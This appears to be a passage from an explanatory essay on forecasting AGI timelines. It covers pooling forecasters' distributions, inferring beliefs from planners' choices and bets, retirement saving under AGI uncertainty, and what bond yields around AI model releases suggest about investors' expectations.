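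Some of this spread comes from how questions are defined and worded, not from beliefs about AI progress. On Metaculus, the choice of milestone alone moves the date by four years. Wording had a far larger effect in a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The combined forecast gave even odds that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but it didn't give even odds of full automation of every occupation until 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should be little or no later than the first, yet it is 69 years later.

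Survey answers also depend on how the question is asked. In these surveys, people asked for the probability that AGI would arrive by a given year implied later dates than people asked for the year by which the probability would reach a given level. A difference of a decade or so between survey medians may therefore be due to wording.

Some forecasts also depend on assumptions that a planner can correct for. The experts' median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, which they thought about 80% likely. Their unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore nearer 40%, and their unconditional median is later than 2050. The AI Futures forecast assumes no slowdown, and the middle of its range for expert-level AI before 2028 is 50%. If there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would rule out arrival by then, the unconditional chance falls to 35%.

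After these corrections, the dates given by AI Futures Project and the expert panel still differ by about two decades, even though both groups describe AI that matches or beats highly skilled people across almost all cognitive work. Most of that gap looks like real disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

### Pooling three forecasters

A planner who can't resolve the disagreement can combine the distributions. The simplest way is a mixture, which is a weighted sum. If F1, F2 and F3 are three forecasters' cumulative probabilities and the weights w1, w2 and w3 add up to one, then:

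F(t) = w1 × F1(t) + w2 × F2(t) + w3 × F3(t)

Before combining forecasts, the planner must convert them so that they all refer to the same event under the same conditions. Mixing one person's date for automated programming with another's date for AGI gives a distribution that doesn't forecast either event.

Suppose three forecasters have medians of 4, 12 and 36 years from now. Each distribution is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale of years, with an 80% interval that runs from one-fifth of the median to five times the median. Proportionally, these distributions are about as wide as Kokotajlo's from early 2026. The three forecasters give AGI a 41%, 13% and 2% chance of arriving within three years. An equally weighted mixture of the three distributions gives 19%.

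| | 10% chance by (years) | 50% chance by (years) | 90% chance by (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early forecaster | 0.8 | 4 | 20 |
| Middle forecaster | 2.4 | 12 | 60 |
| Late forecaster | 7.2 | 36 | 180 |
| Mixture | 1.6 | 12 | 88 |
| Product | 4.7 | 12 | 30 |

For each forecaster, the late end of the 80% interval is 25 times the early end. For the mixture it is 54 times. The reason is a general rule about variance, the usual measure of spread:

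variance of mixture = average variance of the members + variance of the members' means

On a natural-log scale, the mixture's variance is 2.38, which is the forecasts' average variance of 1.58 plus 0.80 from disagreement between the forecasters' means. A mixture's variance is never smaller than the average variance of its members, and the two are equal only when all the means agree.

The last row of the table shows the result of multiplying the three curves together on the same scale and rescaling the product to sum to one. The combined forecast is more confident than any of the three individual forecasts, even though they disagree sharply. The interval shrinks to between 4.7 and 30 years, and the chance of arrival within three years falls to 3%, although one of the three forecasters put it at 41%.

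Multiplying forecasters' distributions is right when each forecaster has independent evidence, as when three instruments with unrelated errors measure the same distance. AGI forecasters mostly look at the same charts, so multiplying their distributions counts the same evidence several times. Also, if one forecaster assigns zero probability to a date, the combined distribution does too, whatever the others assign.

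A compromise is to take the cube root of the product before rescaling, which gives a geometric average. In this example, the result is exactly the middle forecaster's distribution, with an interval of 2.4 to 60 years. This avoids the false confidence but ignores what the other two forecasters' disagreement implies about the planner's own uncertainty. A mixture is the safer default for AGI dates because the planner's main doubt is which forecaster is right.

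Choosing the weights still requires judgement. Giving the early forecaster 50% of the weight, the middle one 30% and the late one 20% raises the chance of arrival within three years from 19% to 25%.

### Ord's case for a wide distribution

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nearly everyone should have a wide distribution for when AGI will arrive, partly because informed people disagree so much. They come from different fields and have different evidence and rules of thumb, which no single person is well placed to judge. A planner with a narrow distribution must think that equally capable people who disagree are very unlikely to have judged the question better. Ord points out that between true equals, the other person is right about half the time.

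Ord also observes that individual forecasters are already very uncertain. Even Kokotajlo's interval spanned about 25 years. Epoch AI's 2023 summary covered several leading forecasts, all with 80% intervals at least 50 years wide. Ord compares the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil for AI able to do 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart but their distributions overlapped heavily, and he thinks a planner "could do a lot worse" than use a mixture of the three.

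Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. His distribution, like the others, has an early peak and a long tail. One reason for the tail, according to AI Futures Project, is that growth in computing power and in the research workforce will probably slow in later years. If AI needs more improvement than expected, each further step will take longer, which spreads the remaining probability over many years.

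Models can also be wrong in ways that their own calculations don't include. In August, a model by Brendan Halstead, one of the AI Futures forecasters, gave the Automated Coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was overconfident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, partly for "unknown unknowns". The exact size of such an adjustment is hard to justify, but a forecaster who makes none is assuming that the model has no important mistakes.

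Ord's argument from disagreement is weaker when forecasters share their evidence. Kokotajlo, for example, lengthened his estimate of the uplift doubling time partly out of deference to Lifland and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. In the worked example, if two more people copy the early forecaster and the planner weights all five equally, the chance of arrival within three years rises from 19% to 28% with no new evidence. Weighting distinct methods instead of individual people prevents this.

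A mixture can also be too narrow when its sources share evidence, because they may all be wrong in the same way. The three AI Futures methods gave similar results in August, but three months later METR's report implied a speed-up to which their model had given a very low probability.

Track records are another reason not to weight everyone equally. The Forecasting Research Institute has acknowledged that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. A planner can use Bayes' rule to update the forecasters' weights after such results. If the early, middle and late forecasters had given chances of 30%, 10% and 5% to a result that then occurred, their equal weights would become 67%, 22% and 11%. The mixture's chance of arrival within three years would rise to 31% before any of them changed their own forecasts.

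But none of these records concerns AGI itself, and someone who predicts next year's benchmarks well may not do as well on a date decades away. AI Futures Project has also erred in both directions. In August it judged that events were moving at only 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and by November progress was faster than its model had predicted. A planner should therefore adjust forecasters' weights cautiously, and not cut anyone's to zero after one surprise.

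The most serious worry about wide distributions is that they can hide a failure to update, since an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years is very hard to prove wrong. TheZvi complains that many people who shortened their timelines after METR's report were only making an update they should have made earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast their work was going. The complaint is partly fair, but companies raising money have reasons to exaggerate, so waiting for outside confirmation was sensible. TheZvi also worries that others are now overreacting and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

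A wide distribution should still change in response to new evidence. For example, evidence three times as likely under early arrival as under later arrival should raise Ord's 10% chance of arrival within three years to 25%. Someone whose probabilities never change after surprises like METR's is probably not using the distribution. One way to check is to ask forecasters with wide distributions to predict next year's measurements, since those predictions can turn out to be wrong.

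The combined forecast also depends on how much weight planners give each source. Ord's March distribution gives roughly a 10% chance of AGI by about the start of 2029. The AI Futures forecast, with the 30% allowance for a slowdown, gives 35% before 2028, so its chance by the start of 2029 is at least that high. The two define the event differently, so any mixture of them is rough. Equal weights give about 22%. Raising the weight on the AI Futures forecast from one-fifth to four-fifths raises the result from 15% to 30%, which still leaves a 70% chance that AGI takes longer.

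## Inferring a distribution from a planner's own choices

Before writing down a timeline distribution, a planner has usually paid into a pension, started a course or turned down a long project. Some of those choices make sense only if AGI is likely, or unlikely, to arrive by a certain date. The planner can work backwards from them to infer a second distribution and compare it with the one they wrote down.

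### Bets as a measure of belief

The idea goes back to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who argued in *Truth and Probability* in the 1920s that the strength of a belief is the extent to which someone is prepared to act on it. The traditional way to measure this, he wrote, is to find the lowest odds at which the person will bet. Someone who will pay at most 30 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains believes to degree 0.3 that it will rain. Ramsey thought this method sound but inexact, because an extra dollar matters less to the rich, some people enjoy gambling, and the offer of a bet can change a person's mind.

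He extended the method to ordinary actions. A traveller at a crossroads takes the road they think is right, then sees someone across the fields who could confirm it. The surer the traveller is, the shorter the detour they will make to ask. If p is their degree of belief that the road is right, then:

1 − p = cost of the longest detour worth making / loss from reaching the wrong place

A traveller who would lose 10 units by taking the wrong road, and would give up at most 2 for a detour to check it, is 80% sure the road is right. Ramsey thought that "all our lives we are in a sense betting", even when we walk to the station expecting a train.

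He also argued that if someone's degrees of belief break the laws of probability, a cunning bookmaker can sell them a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Bruno de Finetti independently required that degrees of belief obey these laws, and he called this coherence. *On the Probability Concept* (De Finetti, 1933) describes how people guide their actions by the probability of their conjectures, and its first example is a budget.

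Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, built a full theory of choice on this idea. His main theorem, as Gaifman and Liu (2018) summarise it in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, is that preferences that satisfy certain postulates determine a probability distribution over the possible states of the world. One postulate is that a person's choice of which event to stake a prize on doesn't depend on the prize. Someone who would rather win a dollar on "no AGI by 2035" than on a coin toss should make the same choice for a thousand dollars.

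### A rule for plans

Suppose a project costs c, has lead time L, and pays b only if AGI has not arrived by then. Its expected benefit is S(L) × b, so it is worth starting only if:

S(L) ≥ c/b

c and b must be in the same units, and c should include the value of whatever else the planner could have done with the money and time. If a project might fail for reasons unrelated to AGI, b is its average benefit after allowing for those failures. If c is 60% of b for Ord's five-year book, the book is worth writing under Ord's distribution, where S(5) is about 0.8, but narrowly not worth writing under the constant 10% hazard, where S(5) is 0.59.

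A project that keeps some value a even if AGI arrives first has a lower threshold:

S(L) ≥ (c − a) / (b − a)

These formulas treat L as known, although completion times are usually uncertain too.

The same rule lets us infer bounds on S(L) from a planner's choices. A planner who accepts a project must think S(L) is at least c/b, and one who rejects it must think S(L) is at most c/b. Because survival probabilities never rise with time, a lower bound at one date also holds at every earlier date, and an upper bound also holds at every later date. The figures below are for a hypothetical research funder.

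| Project | Lead time | c | b | c/b | Funds it? | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training course | 2 years | 30 | 40 | 0.75 | Yes | S(2) ≥ 0.75 |
| Handbook | 5 years | 11 | 20 | 0.55 | Yes | S(5) ≥ 0.55 |
| Doctoral scholarships | 6 years | 60 | 80 | 0.75 | No | S(6) ≤ 0.75 |
| Research institute | 10 years | 100 | 250 | 0.40 | Yes | S(10) ≥ 0.40 |
| University department | 20 years | 90 | 200 | 0.45 | No | S(20) ≤ 0.45 |

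Together, the rows imply that S(6) and S(10) both lie between 0.40 and 0.75. The funder's median date for AGI must be between 5 and 20 years away, because S(5) is above one half and S(20) is below it. Assuming a constant hazard narrows this range to between roughly 7.5 and 14.5 years, because only yearly hazards between about 4.7% and 8.8% fit all five choices.

Even these loose bounds rule out some well-known forecasts. Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026 gave a 37% chance of no AGI by January 2033, about seven years later, so his S(10) was at most 0.37. A funder that claimed to hold that distribution and still paid for the institute would contradict itself, unless it expected the institute to be useful after AGI.

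A choice gives a tight bound only when the planner found it difficult. Accepting a bargain with a c/b of 0.1 shows almost nothing. Choices also reveal little about how a planner ranks the options passed over. In Savage's example, a hot man prefers a swim to a shower and a shower to a beer. If he is offered all three and takes the swim, his choice doesn't show that he prefers the shower to the beer. Savage describes a remedy suggested by W. Allen Wallis, in which the man ranks all three, a random draw picks two of them, and he gets whichever he ranked higher. A funder can do something similar by ranking every proposal before it knows its budget.

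### A pair of choices that no distribution can justify

Suppose the same funder refuses a four-year evidence review that costs 24 and would be worth 40, because "AGI will be here by then". It also renews a fellowship scheme that costs 70 and would be worth 100 after twelve years. Refusing the review implies that S(4) is at most 0.60, and renewing the fellowships implies that S(12) is at least 0.70. No distribution fits both choices, because the probability that AGI has not arrived can't be higher after twelve years than after four.

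The funder is also wasting money if it could expand the reviews in proportion, because they would be worth more than the fellowships in every case where the fellowships are worth anything. Spending 70 on reviews would be worth 117 if AGI took more than four years, while spending 70 on fellowships is worth 100, and only if AGI takes more than twelve.

The funder can repair this by starting with its beliefs. If on reflection it puts S(4) at 0.8 and S(12) at 0.5, it should fund the review and drop the fellowships. If it puts them at 0.85 and 0.72, it should fund both. Alternatively, it can redesign the plan to deliver half the benefit by year four and the rest by year twelve. With S(4) at 0.8 and S(12) at 0.5, the expected value would be 50 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.5 = 65, which still doesn't cover a cost of 70 but would cover 60.

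The funder may also have left some benefits out of its calculation. If the fellows would be worth 40 even after AGI, funding the scheme only requires S(12) to be at least 0.5, and the contradiction disappears. But if the review would also be worth 10 after AGI, refusing it implies that S(4) is at most 0.47, and the contradiction returns. A planner can explain away almost any inconsistency by adding benefits to the project it favours, so it should list such benefits for every project before comparing them.

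### Probability multiplied by value

The main obstacle to inferring beliefs from choices is that people care about money more in some futures than in others. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, illustrates the problem with a case from Robert Aumann's letter to Savage. Mr Smith's wife faces an operation that will either cure or kill her, and she wants his honest opinion of her chances. A decision theorist offers him bets to find out what he believes.

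Suppose he thinks she has an even chance of surviving, but expects to enjoy money only half as much if she dies. He will then bet as if her chance of surviving were two-thirds. If nothing would matter to him after her death, he won't bet anything on it, and he will seem certain that she will live. In both cases his preferences satisfy all of Savage's postulates, so the theorist can't tell from them that the inferred probability is wrong. Economists call utility that depends on the outcome in this way state-dependent.

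The same happens with bets on AGI. Let p be the probability that AGI arrives by some date, and m the worth of a dollar after AGI relative to a dollar without it. For small bets, an observer who ignores m will infer:

apparent probability = p × m / (p × m + 1 − p)

| Worth of a dollar after AGI (m) | Apparent probability when p is 50% |
|---|---|
| 0 (extinction, or money loses all value) | 0% |
| 0.1 | 9% |
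| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 (savings buy far more) | 75% |

More bets of the same kind can't separate a planner's probabilities from their utilities. Baccelli notes that every predicted choice stays the same if we multiply the probabilities by any set of positive factors, divide the utilities by the same factors, and rescale the probabilities to sum to one.

Ramsey partly anticipated the difficulty. He began with propositions he called ethically neutral, whose truth makes no difference to the bettor's welfare, and used them to measure how much the bettor valued different outcomes. Few people are neutral about AGI. Ramsey's method can also measure beliefs about events people care about, but only by assuming that any level of value could be reached whether or not the event happens. That assumption may fail for AGI, because if AGI kills everyone, it is hard to see what prize could compensate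 the bettor.

The c/b rule avoids much of this difficulty. The planner pays the cost today and receives the benefit in a future without AGI, where money should be worth roughly what it is now. Someone who thinks money will be useless after AGI still reveals S(L) by accepting or rejecting such projects. The difficulty returns when a project keeps some value after AGI, because an observer then has to guess the value of a as well.

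### Bets and questions that reduce the problem

One solution is to pay the pessimist in advance, so that they can spend the money while it is still useful. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, the economist Bryan Caplan describes two bets he has made this way. In 2017 he bet against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects AI to destroy humanity. Caplan paid at the start and gets back twice as much, adjusted for inflation, if there are still humans on the Earth's surface on 1 January 2030.

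Writing on Econlib (2017), Caplan called his bet with Yudkowsky mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, because at that rate his money would double by 2030 anyway. If he could earn only 2%, $100 would grow to $129, and the bet would favour him as long as he thought humanity's chance of surviving was above 65%. If Yudkowsky faced the same interest rate and bet only for the money, he must have thought the chance of AI killing everyone by 2030 was at least 35%. If only AGI could do this, he must have thought AGI by 2030 was at least that likely. Caplan's side of the bet gives no such bound, because he could have expected AGI soon and thought it harmless.

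*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes a larger and shorter bet. Grilo paid Colbourn 10,000 euros and will get 20,000 back if AI hasn't killed everyone by the end of 2027. Colbourn had said that AGI was zero to five years away and about 90% likely to bring doom. Assuming he could earn 5% a year elsewhere, Grilo calculated that he would break even if he expected to receive 60% of the repayment, and he expected to receive 90%. The 90% also accounts for the risk that Colbourn survives but can't or won't pay, so it understates Grilo's confidence in human survival.

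Prepayment doesn't remove other motives for betting. The economist Scott Sumner asked in a comment on Econlib how Caplan's bet differed from any other loan, and suggested that the point might be for two prominent intellectuals to go on record. Colbourn's bet is equivalent to borrowing at about 21% a year. If he could have borrowed from a bank on similar terms at 8%, the bank loan would have been cheaper in every future where he had to repay. Accepting the bet would then be better evidence of a wish to publicise his view, or to support Grilo's causes, than of his probability. Bets on milestones due well before AGI, such as next year's test results, avoid the problem of worthless winnings, but the planner must then decide what each milestone implies about AGI.

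Another approach is to ask hypothetical questions. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, proposed comparing a person's actual preferences with those they would have under a given probability distribution. Suppose a planner imagines that AGI has exactly a 50% chance of arriving by 2036. On that assumption, $100 paid only if AGI arrives seems as good to them as $20 paid only if it doesn't. For small sums, this means a dollar after AGI is worth 0.2 of a dollar without it. With their actual beliefs, the planner would swap the $100 for $30 paid only if AGI doesn't arrive. So:

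p × 0.2 × 100 = (1 − p) × 30

This gives p = 60%. An observer who ignored the first answer would have inferred 23%.

*On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) shows that the 1983 method doesn't always give a unique probability, because it depends on an arbitrary choice of hypothetical distribution. A related method by Karni and Schmeidler does better. It would recover Mr Smith's belief if his wife's death halved the value of money to him. If her death made money worthless to him, the method could show only that he refused to bet because of his values, and it would not determine his probability.

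Baccelli's main point is that any complete solution must use preferences that no actual choice can reveal. This is a serious problem for an economist who wants to observe behaviour, but less so for planners examining themselves, who can answer questions about their own preferences. These planners should first state a probability directly, then use their answers to check it.

### Retirement saving

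Retirement saving is a good test because many people do it and the lead time is long. The researcher David Denkenberger has proposed that if there is an X% chance of no transformative AI by the time you retire, you should save X% of what you would otherwise save.

A small model shows when this is right. Suppose someone has an income of 1 while working, saves s, and lives on the savings in retirement. There is no interest, and savings are worth nothing after AGI. With logarithmic utility, where each doubling of spending adds the same amount of welfare, the person chooses s to maximise:

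log(1 − s) + S × log(s)

If S is the chance of reaching retirement without AGI, the best share to save is s = S/(1 + S). With no risk of AGI, the planner saves one half, so the best saving as a share of this normal amount is 2S/(1 + S). At a 50% chance of no AGI, that is 67%, well above the 50% in Denkenberger's rule. Each dollar matters more when there are fewer of them, so halving savings would leave the planner too poor in the futures where they reach retirement without AGI.

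Most of that gap comes from the model's assumption that people normally save half their income. If retirement has a weight w below 1 relative to working life, the share becomes S(1 + w)/(1 + wS). Someone who would normally save 15% of their income has a w of about 0.18.

| Chance of no AGI by retirement | Share of normal saving, if normal is half of income | Share of normal saving, if normal is 15% of income |
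|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 91% |
| 75% | 86% | 78% |
| 50% | 67% | 54% |
| 25% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 18% | 12% |

At ordinary saving rates, Denkenberger's rule is therefore a decent approximation under log utility. He thought the right amount was probably somewhat higher than the rule gives.

Inferring beliefs from saving is much less reliable than using beliefs to decide how much to save. If someone saves 80% of the normal amount in the first version of the model, log utility implies that they see a 67% chance of no AGI by retirement. If their relative risk aversion is three times as high, the same behaviour implies a 30% chance. The answer also changes if savings keep a fraction v of their value after AGI, because S in the formula becomes S + (1 − S)v. A person who saves 86% of the normal amount may see a 75% chance of no AGI and expect AGI to make savings worthless, or see a 50% chance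 and expect savings to keep half their value after AGI.

People disagree widely about v. The opening post of the online discussion *Rational retirement plans* claims that superintelligence will probably arrive within 20 years and make savings pointless, because it will either destroy humanity or make a good life almost free. Several replies describe futures in between, such as a period when new medical treatments exist but only the wealthy can get them quickly. Others give reasons for saving unrelated to AGI dates, including tax breaks, emergencies, the freedom to leave a job, and a sense of normality.

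An employer's matching contribution can make it hard to infer a person's belief about AGI from their saving. If the employer adds a dollar for each dollar saved, c/b halves, so a person who would otherwise need an 80% chance of no AGI to justify saving needs only 40%. Voluntary saving above the matched amount is more informative, as is a change in saving after a change of forecast.

In *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?*, another online discussion, a young doctor in India says he is saving for a future in which AGI comes slowly and many people lose their jobs. He considers that future less likely than not, but prepares for it because he thinks a fast arrival would either fix everything or kill everyone, and his savings wouldn't matter in either case. An observer who took his saving as a forecast of late AGI would infer the opposite of what he believes. Another participant,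 more worried about AI than before, still plans to save and retire early because abandoning the plan would make them anxious.

### Habit, risk aversion and what the check can show

These cases support the objection that the method treats the effects of habit, social norms and caution as evidence of beliefs about AI. Research on how people choose strengthens this objection. Shafer (1986) wrote in *Savage Revisited* that three decades of research had shown that people often violate Savage's postulates, and he argued that this undermines even the claim that rational people should obey them. If someone's choices don't follow from any single set of probabilities, there may be no distribution behind them to infer.

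The reply is that the method checks for consistency and doesn't claim to discover a hidden belief. Ramsey moved toward this view in *Probability and Partial Belief*, a 1929 postscript to his essay. There he replaced his psychological account of probability with one in which probability is a consistency condition on the theory that people maximise expected utility. On this view, the funder with the review and the fellowships doesn't need to have had a distribution in mind. It learns that its two decisions can't both be right on the figures it gave.

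This reply succeeds, but it limits how a planner can use the results. A funder doesn't learn anything about AI by rejecting ten-year projects. If it added the distribution implied by its own choices to a mixture of forecasts, it would count its existing opinions twice. Other people's choices can be evidence when those people know something the planner doesn't, which is why market prices are worth looking at.

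Risk aversion also distorts different choices in different ways. A cautious planner wants better odds than c/b before starting a risky project, so accepting one still shows that S(L) is at least c/b. Rejecting one shows less, because caution alone might explain it. With retirement saving, caution could explain why someone saves a lot, but not why they save little. So suppose someone gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within four years, then starts an eight-year training programme that costs 70% of what it would be worth without AGI and would be worth nothing with it. Risk aversion can't explain that choice. They may have started out of habit or because their friends did, but that would be a reason to reconsider the programme.

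## Inferring beliefs from market prices and company investment

Investors who misjudge AI lose money, so they have a reason to learn about it. Economists have tried to infer investors' expectations about AI from long-term interest rates and from technology companies' spending on data centres.

### Why AGI should raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise if investors expect AI to transform the world soon, whether they expect it to go well or badly. People who expect to be either far richer or dead in ten years have little reason to save now. With fewer people willing to lend, borrowers have to offer higher rates.

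The formula behind this is the Ramsey rule, which economists named after the same Frank Ramsey who measured beliefs by bets:

r = ρ + δ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future out of impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and g is the growth rate of consumption. σ measures how much people dislike uneven spending over time and, in simple models, also their risk aversion. With σ = 1, ρ = 1%, no extinction risk and 2% growth, the real rate is 3%. If growth rises to 30% a year, which is how Chow and colleagues define transformative AI that goes well, the real rate is 31%. If growth stays at 2% but the yearly chance of extinction is 10%, it is 13%. Real rates never exceeded 5% in the data Chow and colleagues examined.

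These examples assume that everyone knows what is coming. To allow for uncertainty, let S(h) be the probability that AGI has not arrived when a bond matures in h years, and let m be the worth of a dollar after AGI relative to a dollar without it, as in the discussion of bets. If r0 is the yield the bond would have if AGI were impossible, then:

yield = r0 − ln[S(h) + (1 − S(h)) × m] / h

As before, m is 0 if money is worthless after AGI. Under Chow and colleagues' assumptions, m is small even without extinction or unlimited abundance. Ten years of 30% growth would leave people about eleven times richer than ten years of 2% growth, so, if σ = 1, an extra dollar would be worth about an eleventh as much.

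The table shows how many percentage points three of the earlier forecasts would add to real yields if all investors shared them. The forecasts define the event differently, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Forecast | Chance of no AGI | m = 0 | m = 0.5 | m = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | 37% after 7 years | +14.2 | +5.4 | −3.9 |
| Ord | 50% after 12 years | +5.8 | +2.4 | −1.9 |
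| Forecasting Research Institute experts | 60% after 24 years | +2.1 | +0.9 | −0.8 |

The last column matters because several economists now think m could be above 1 for the people who buy bonds. In that case, expecting AGI would lower interest rates.

### What the level of rates implies

At the end of 2022, real yields on American government bonds were 1.6% at both ten and thirty years. In the online post that became their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" transformative AI within ten years. They wrote that either investors were right and timelines were long, or investors were wrong and anyone who knew better could make money by betting that rates would rise.

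Other forecasters adopted the argument. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) cites a one-year real rate of 1.2% as "utterly at odds" with AGI in the next 20 years. That is a mistake, because the rate on a one-year loan depends on what people expect to happen over the next year. The paper's thirty-year rate of 1.6% is more relevant.

The thirty-year real rate has since risen. Halperin put it at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years, in an interview recorded at the end of March 2026 (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). He thought monetary policy probably explained most of the rise since the pandemic, though companies' borrowing to build data centres was probably adding to it. In his view, rates this low still show that markets don't confidently expect 30% growth in the coming decades. But he accepted that growth of 5%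 a year, which would itself be astounding, would be hard to detect in interest rates. This is because, under the Ramsey rule with σ = 1, three extra points of growth starting in 15 years would add only 1.5 points to a thirty-year yield, and yields have moved by more than that since the pandemic for other reasons.

A worse problem for a planner who wants a probability is that nobody can observe r0, the real rate without AGI. The thirty-year real rate averaged 0.7% in 2022. If r0 equals that average and money will be worthless after AGI, a thirty-year real yield of 2.75% implies a 46% chance of AGI within thirty years, but if r0 is 2.75%, the same yield implies no chance. Shorter bonds are a better test of early arrival, because a 50% chance that money becomes worthless within ten years adds 6.9 percentage points to a ten-year yield but might add only 2.3 to a thirty-year one.

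Reasonable evidence links interest rates to economic growth when growth is at ordinary levels. Chow and colleagues found that in the US, UK, Australia and Canada, higher yields on inflation-linked bonds tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They found a similar link using surveys of growth expectations, and using new patents as a sign of future growth. For extinction risk, they had to rely on evidence about individuals' risk of death. In Malawi, people saved more once a new AIDS treatment had lengthened their lives. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but nobody has measured how a shared risk of extinction affects interest rates.

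### Yields around the release of new models

One way around the unknown r0 is to look at changes in yields over a few weeks, when most other influences should average out. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi 2025, revised July 2026) does this for 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If investors took those releases as signs of faster progress, yields should have risen under the Ramsey rule.

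Bond yields fell around the releases of AI models, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks afterward. The fall typically began 10 to 15 trading days before a release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models.

Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases by whether the median date on Metaculus's stronger AGI question had moved earlier or later in the surrounding weeks. It moved earlier for 17 releases and later for 13. Almost all of the clear falls in yields came around releases in the first group.

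Thirty events is a small sample, and bond markets react to many things besides AI, so the researchers tested whether chance could explain the pattern. The first test replaced the real release dates with random ones from the same calendar year, 5,000 times, and compared the results. The second kept the dates but shifted the series of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. The table gives the p-values, which are the probabilities of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect. They are adjusted because the researchers tested many bonds at once.

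| Releases | Test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All 30 | Shifted yields | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Metaculus date moved earlier (17) | Random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Metaculus date moved earlier (17) | Shifted yields | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Metaculus date moved later (13) | Random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| Metaculus date moved later (13) | Shifted yields | 1.000 | 1.000 |

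The evidence is good for the 17 releases and the shorter window, and weaker elsewhere. The shorter window is justified partly by when yields fell in these same data. Doubling the smaller p-value to allow for having tried two windows gives random-date results of 0.078 for all releases and 0.014 for the 17. The pattern held when any single release was dropped, including the one four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023. Dropping two or three releases did not change the direction, but for some combinations the result was no longer statistically significant. The share price of Nvidia, which makes the chips that several of these companies use, mostly did not move unusually.

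### What a fall in yields could mean

In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, one representative investor prices every asset. If this investor has a risk aversion of 2, the average release would have lowered their expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. Alternatively, it would have lowered the yearly probability of extinction or unlimited abundance by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the reductions would total 1.47 and 2.93 points, respectively.

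The second figure is very hard to believe. A yearly probability of 2.93% compounds to 59% over thirty years. Unless other news kept pushing the probability back up, investors must have started in November 2022 with at least that high an estimate of the chance of extinction or abundance, then lowered it by that much as AI improved. Another of the paper's results also counts against this explanation. Extinction or abundance would make ordinary and inflation-linked Treasury bonds equally worthless, so a change in the probability of either outcome should not affect the ratio of their prices, but the ratio did change at maturities of nine years or more.

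People have drawn opposite conclusions from the same falls. When the first version of the paper came out, covering only releases from 2023 and 2024, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, answered its title with "No". The revised paper concludes that investors take the possibility seriously, because releases moved the price of bonds with no direct connection to AI. That conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't establish whether investors expect faster growth, slower growth or something else.

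*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that when transformative AI arrives, each household will control a share of the AI's labour that depends on the household's wealth at the time. Households therefore compete to own capital beforehand and accept a low return on it. Borrowers must offer higher interest to attract savings that would otherwise go into capital. In the model, one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without this competition.

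His 2026 paper reaches the opposite result. Growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). The gains from AI go to owners of risky assets, while the people who set the price of safe bonds may own few shares and depend on wages that AI lowers. They expect to be poorer even as the economy booms, so a safe dollar after AGI is worth more to them, and m is above 1. Chow and colleagues had answered an earlier form of this argument by saying that the rich have the most influence on asset prices, so their wish to spend early would dominate. That reply is weaker if the rich mostly hold shares and leave safe bonds to others.

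There are at least three more explanations for falling yields:

- Rich households save a larger share of what they gain, so an AI boom that mostly enriches them could increase the demand for safe assets. The economist Ricardo Caballero has proposed a version of this.
- Faster growth would make American government debt easier to repay, so investors would accept a lower yield on it. But the price of insurance against an American default hardly moved around the releases, which counts against this one.
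- Investors may want long bonds as protection in an uncertain period. PIMCO's *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates* attributes about half of the fall to a smaller term premium, the extra yield that investors want for holding long bonds instead of a series of short ones. PIMCO manages bond funds, so it has an interest in the subject.

Growth might also take a form that doesn't make an extra dollar less valuable. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" covers different things. If AI invents treatments that nobody can buy today, people may want to save for them. Andrews and Farboodi note that the 2026 version of Chow and colleagues' paper lists models with new goods among those in which rates could stay flat or fall.

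None of these explains why yields fell when Metaculus dates moved earlier but didn't rise when the dates moved later. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even the disappointing releases were mildly good news. Around those 13 releases, the Metaculus probability of human-level AI before 2040 still rose by 0.5 percentage points on average, compared with 1.3 for the other 17.

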